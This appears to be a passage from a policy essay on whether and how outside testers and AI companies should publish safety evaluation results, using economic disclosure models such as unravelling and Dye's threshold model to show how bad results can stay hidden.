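Publishing test results lets outsiders check a company's claims. The AI Security Institute argues that independent tests provide a separate source of verification and support public confidence by removing real or perceived conflicts of interest. Outsiders benefit from these tests only if they learn the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests on chemical and biological dangers, calls rigorous reporting essential for public oversight. It also notes that several developers say they treat AI safety as a science, and developers often present results in the style of scientific papers. Readers can fairly expect such papers to include enough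 detail for others to assess the work.

Many model reports give test results without enough detail for readers to check them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. All three included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and some details appeared in none of them. The study found that developers across the industry rarely gave example questions or described in detail how they had drawn out the model's abilities.

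Readers may also mistake a clean published result for a safety certificate. A tester can address this by printing the test's limits beside the result, as Apollo did for Astra. Withholding the result would leave customers with only the company's own description, which is likely to be more favourable.

Another argument for publication is that it helps people who have no access to the model or the test. Hickok points out that companies taking part in the American scheme will presumably learn their own scores, but many cybersecurity professionals who protect critical infrastructure will not see them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* argues that results can help outsiders forecast dangerous abilities and prepare for them, for example by developing defences sooner. A water company that knew what a new model could do to an undefended network might install its overdue updates.

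Governments can be in the same position as the water company. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, says that Anthropic did not give Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI. The company explained that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. UK AISI is one of the best-funded testing institutes in the world, but most countries have no such institute and depend almost entirely on what others publish.

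The American reply is that a delay gives defenders at home a head start. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. Private sharing between governments could then give allies the findings without informing attackers. Google DeepMind's safety framework takes roughly this approach. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage under which the company might send a government an evaluation's design, its results and any tests of their robustness. This may work well for a close ally, but it doesn't help the water company or a country outside the arrangement.

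Publication also makes selective reporting easier to detect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. Suppose the product being tested has no effect, and each trial has a 5% chance of showing one by accident. The chance of at least one false success is:

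1 − 0.95³ = 14%.

If a trial has a 5% chance of succeeding by accident, the chance that at least one of 20 independent trials will do so is 64%. A reader who sees only the successful trial would think the chance was 5%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, calls this the "file-drawer" risk, after the place where researchers leave disappointing results. It asks evaluators to say whether they ran unreported tests on earlier versions of the model, and what restrictions limited publication.

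If a company lists the tests it planned to use in its release decision, readers can see which results are missing. The company doesn't have to publish every test. It could reasonably object that it runs thousands of small tests during development and that publishing them all would bury the important ones.

### Intermediate options

A tester or company can disclose a test without publishing the full results. The least risky option is to publish a notice that the test took place, with the model's name and the test dates. An attacker learns almost nothing from such a notice, and if it appears on release day, it doesn't reveal the company's plans to competitors. Some customers will take the tester's name as an endorsement, but the tester can reduce that risk by stating what it did and did not assess.

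A notice alone doesn't give someone enough information to decide whether to use the model. It is still the obvious minimum, because the only argument for secrecy that applies strongly to it is the worry that companies might refuse tests.

Delaying publication is a better way to handle unrepaired flaws, and the right delay depends on the flaw. The AI Security Institute estimated that light automated tests would take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, while its most intensive tests could take several weeks. A report within a month or two of release therefore seems feasible for many tests. A much longer delay would weaken the argument that outsiders can use the results to prepare.

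A delay is also easy to extend. If a company promises to publish "once mitigations are complete", it can keep deciding that they aren't. A date fixed before the test begins is harder to evade, especially if the company must explain any extension publicly. *Evaluation Cards* suggests publishing a timeline of when each audience received the results. Readers could then see, for instance, that a company knew about a flaw five months before its customers did.

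A tester can also wait and publish results for many models together. The UK's AI Security Institute began evaluating frontier systems in November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents its first public analysis of trends in those tests. Such a report is useful to a government planning its defences, but it comes too late to help a customer choose between two models on the day they are released.

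The best general option is probably a short summary written by the tester, who usually has less of a stake than the company in how it reads. The tester can report how often an attack succeeded without describing the attack. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* similarly recommends that sensitive material be handled by redacting details that are not core to the results and restricting the riskiest reports. Its scale of what companies might tell outside evaluators about internal tests also suggests how much a public summary should contain. The lowest level consists of assertions about the tests, the middle adds the method, sample size and confidence intervals, and the highest includes full reports and red-teaming transcripts. Most of the middle level could be published without helping an attacker.

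A summary still depends on the tester's judgement, and on the company's edits if it has the right to make them. Readers also have to trust any methods that are kept secret.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a check on classified tests that doesn't require publication. The director of the National Security Agency both sets and applies the standard, so nobody outside can catch an error. The proposal would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't rely on AI companies for funding. This would probably improve the tests, but it would do less for public confidence because the centres already work for the agencies whose benchmark they would assess.

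*Evaluation Cards* also mentions a technical aid, hashes, which are short codes calculated from a document's contents. Before a test, the tester writes down what it will measure and what score would be worrying, keeps the document private and publishes its hash. If the tester later releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text is the same, since even a one-word change would produce a different hash. The tester therefore can't lower its standards after seeing the score. But the method can't make the tester release the document, and it doesn't protect against a second test that nobody recorded.

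### When silence means bad news

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the early 1980s. A seller knows a product's quality, buyers don't, and the seller can choose whether to show them proof. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) found that buyers expect any information the seller withholds to be unfavourable. Economists call this result "unravelling", and its other standard source is *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981).

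Suppose an outside test scores the safeguards of the invented model Heron between 0 (useless) and 1 (excellent), with every score equally likely. Many companies have models like Heron. Everyone knows that each company has a score, anyone can check a published score, and publishing is free.

If all the companies stay silent, the public expects each to have the average score, 0.5. Every company above 0.5 would therefore look better if it published. Once those companies have published, the silent ones must score between 0 and 0.5, so the public expects 0.25 from them. Now the companies above 0.25 want to publish as well. The estimate for the rest falls to 0.125, then to 0.0625, and so on. In the end, only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing, so the public can assume that any silent company scored 0.

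This outcome does not require a law. But in practice companies often withhold information, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

### How bad results can hide

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) credits him with explaining why unravelling might not happen. In his model, investors don't know whether the manager has any information, so a silent manager may have bad news or no news, and a manager with no news can't prove that they have none.

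The same uncertainty surrounds an AI model when the public doesn't know whether anyone tested it. Let *p* be the probability that a test result exists. The company publishes a result above some threshold *t* and hides anything lower. When the company is silent, there are two possibilities:

- No result exists, with probability 1 − *p*. The expected score is then the ordinary average, ½.
- A result exists but is below *t*, with probability *pt*. The expected score is then *t*/2.

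The public's estimate for a silent company is the average of these, weighted by their probabilities:

[(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

A company whose score is exactly *t* should be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this estimate must equal *t*. Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives:

(*p*/2)*t*² + (1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0.

The positive solution is *t* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ [1 + √(1 − *p*)]. The table shows what it implies. Because every score is equally likely, *t* is also the share of existing results that companies hide.

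| Probability that a result exists (*p*) | Threshold for publishing (*t*) | Chance that a silent company is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 1 | 0 | Only a score of 0 stays hidden |

At *p* = 0.5, a company with a very low score of 0.05 can stay silent and be treated as if it had scored 0.41, because the public can't tell it apart from companies that have no result. Those companies are also treated as if they had scored 0.41, whereas the public would otherwise expect 0.5 from them.

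Suppose Heron scored 0.3 and the public thinks there is an even chance that someone tested it. If the company says nothing, the public will estimate a score of 0.41, so the company does better by staying silent. Then UK AISI confirms that it tested Heron and gave the company the result. For this model *p* is now 1, and the public would take silence to mean a score near 0, so the company does better by publishing the 0.3. The institute hasn't published the score itself, but its confirmation puts pressure on the company to do so.

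The notice can work even if it reaches only some people. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* studies a market in which each investor has some chance of knowing whether the firm has received information. As that chance rises, the firm's threshold for publishing falls. The notice must name the model, though, because a bare total, such as NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations, hardly changes *p* for any one model.

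Dye's model also leaves out an AI company's option to refuse a test. In the worked example, chance determines whether a result exists. If naming the tested models makes it damaging to hide a bad result, a company that expects one may decline to take part, which makes the worry about voluntary testing more serious. A tester could respond by also listing important models that it asked for and did not receive. The public could then hold the refusal against the company, although there are more innocent reasons to refuse a test than to hide a result.

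### Why silence is harder to interpret in AI testing

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unravelling requires a seller who can prove any true claim. AI companies usually can't. A published score may depend on the version of the model, the number of attempts or the treatment of refusals, and readers often can't repeat the test. If a good score is hard to verify, a company gains less by publishing it, and the public has less reason to suspect that a silent company is hiding a bad one.

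The company also has many results, and outsiders don't know how many. The same paper notes that unravelling fails in models where the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender can't prove that it has none. A company with 40 results could publish the best ten in a long system card without appearing silent. Naming the outside tester helps only partly, because the tester may have run several tests and the company may report only one.

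It isn't clear which results count as bad news. A record score on a hacking test should worry a government, but it may attract customers who want a powerful model. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that outsiders' uncertainty about what a firm gains or loses by disclosing can lead the firm to disclose unfavourable news systematically. A company's willingness to publish an alarming capability score is therefore weak evidence that it would publish an equally alarming failure of its safeguards.

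Publication has costs as well. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, used such costs to explain why managers disclose selectively even when their announcements can be verified. Return to the case where everyone knows a result exists, and suppose that publishing costs a company the equivalent of 0.1 on the quality scale. The average score of the silent companies is *t*/2, so the company at the threshold is indifferent when:

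*t* − 0.1 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 0.2.

A fifth of the results now stay hidden, although nobody doubts that the tests took place. If the harm from publishing is 0.5 or more, no company publishes. For AI tests, the harm might be a security risk, a lost trade secret or a lawsuit. The public can't see how large it is, so a company hiding an embarrassing result can always claim that publishing it would be dangerous. That claim is more believable for a transcript than for a score, so withholding a score is more suspicious.

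The public may also fail to notice. Suppose half of Heron's potential customers never ask about testing and assume an average score of 0.5 unless they hear otherwise, while the other half reason correctly. If the company cares equally about both groups, the threshold with free publication rises from 0 to one third:

½ × 0.5 + ½ × (⅓ ÷ 2) = ⅓.

A third of the results would stay hidden even if UK AISI had confirmed every test. Most people who use a chatbot have probably never looked for its system card, so half may be optimistic. Most of the pressure to disclose comes from large business customers, journalists and regulators, who are more attentive.

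A company often isn't the only party that decides whether to publish test results. *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams* (2023) models a group that must decide together whether to disclose its members' results, and identifies conditions under which full disclosure can't be an equilibrium. The public can't assume the worst about every member of a silent group, because one with good news may have been outvoted. With AI tests, the company may want to publish and the government tester may object, or the reverse. Each can then let outsiders suspect the other of blocking publication. A tester that wants to avoid this could say who withheld permission, much as Transluce has promised to list the requests for access that OpenAI refuses.
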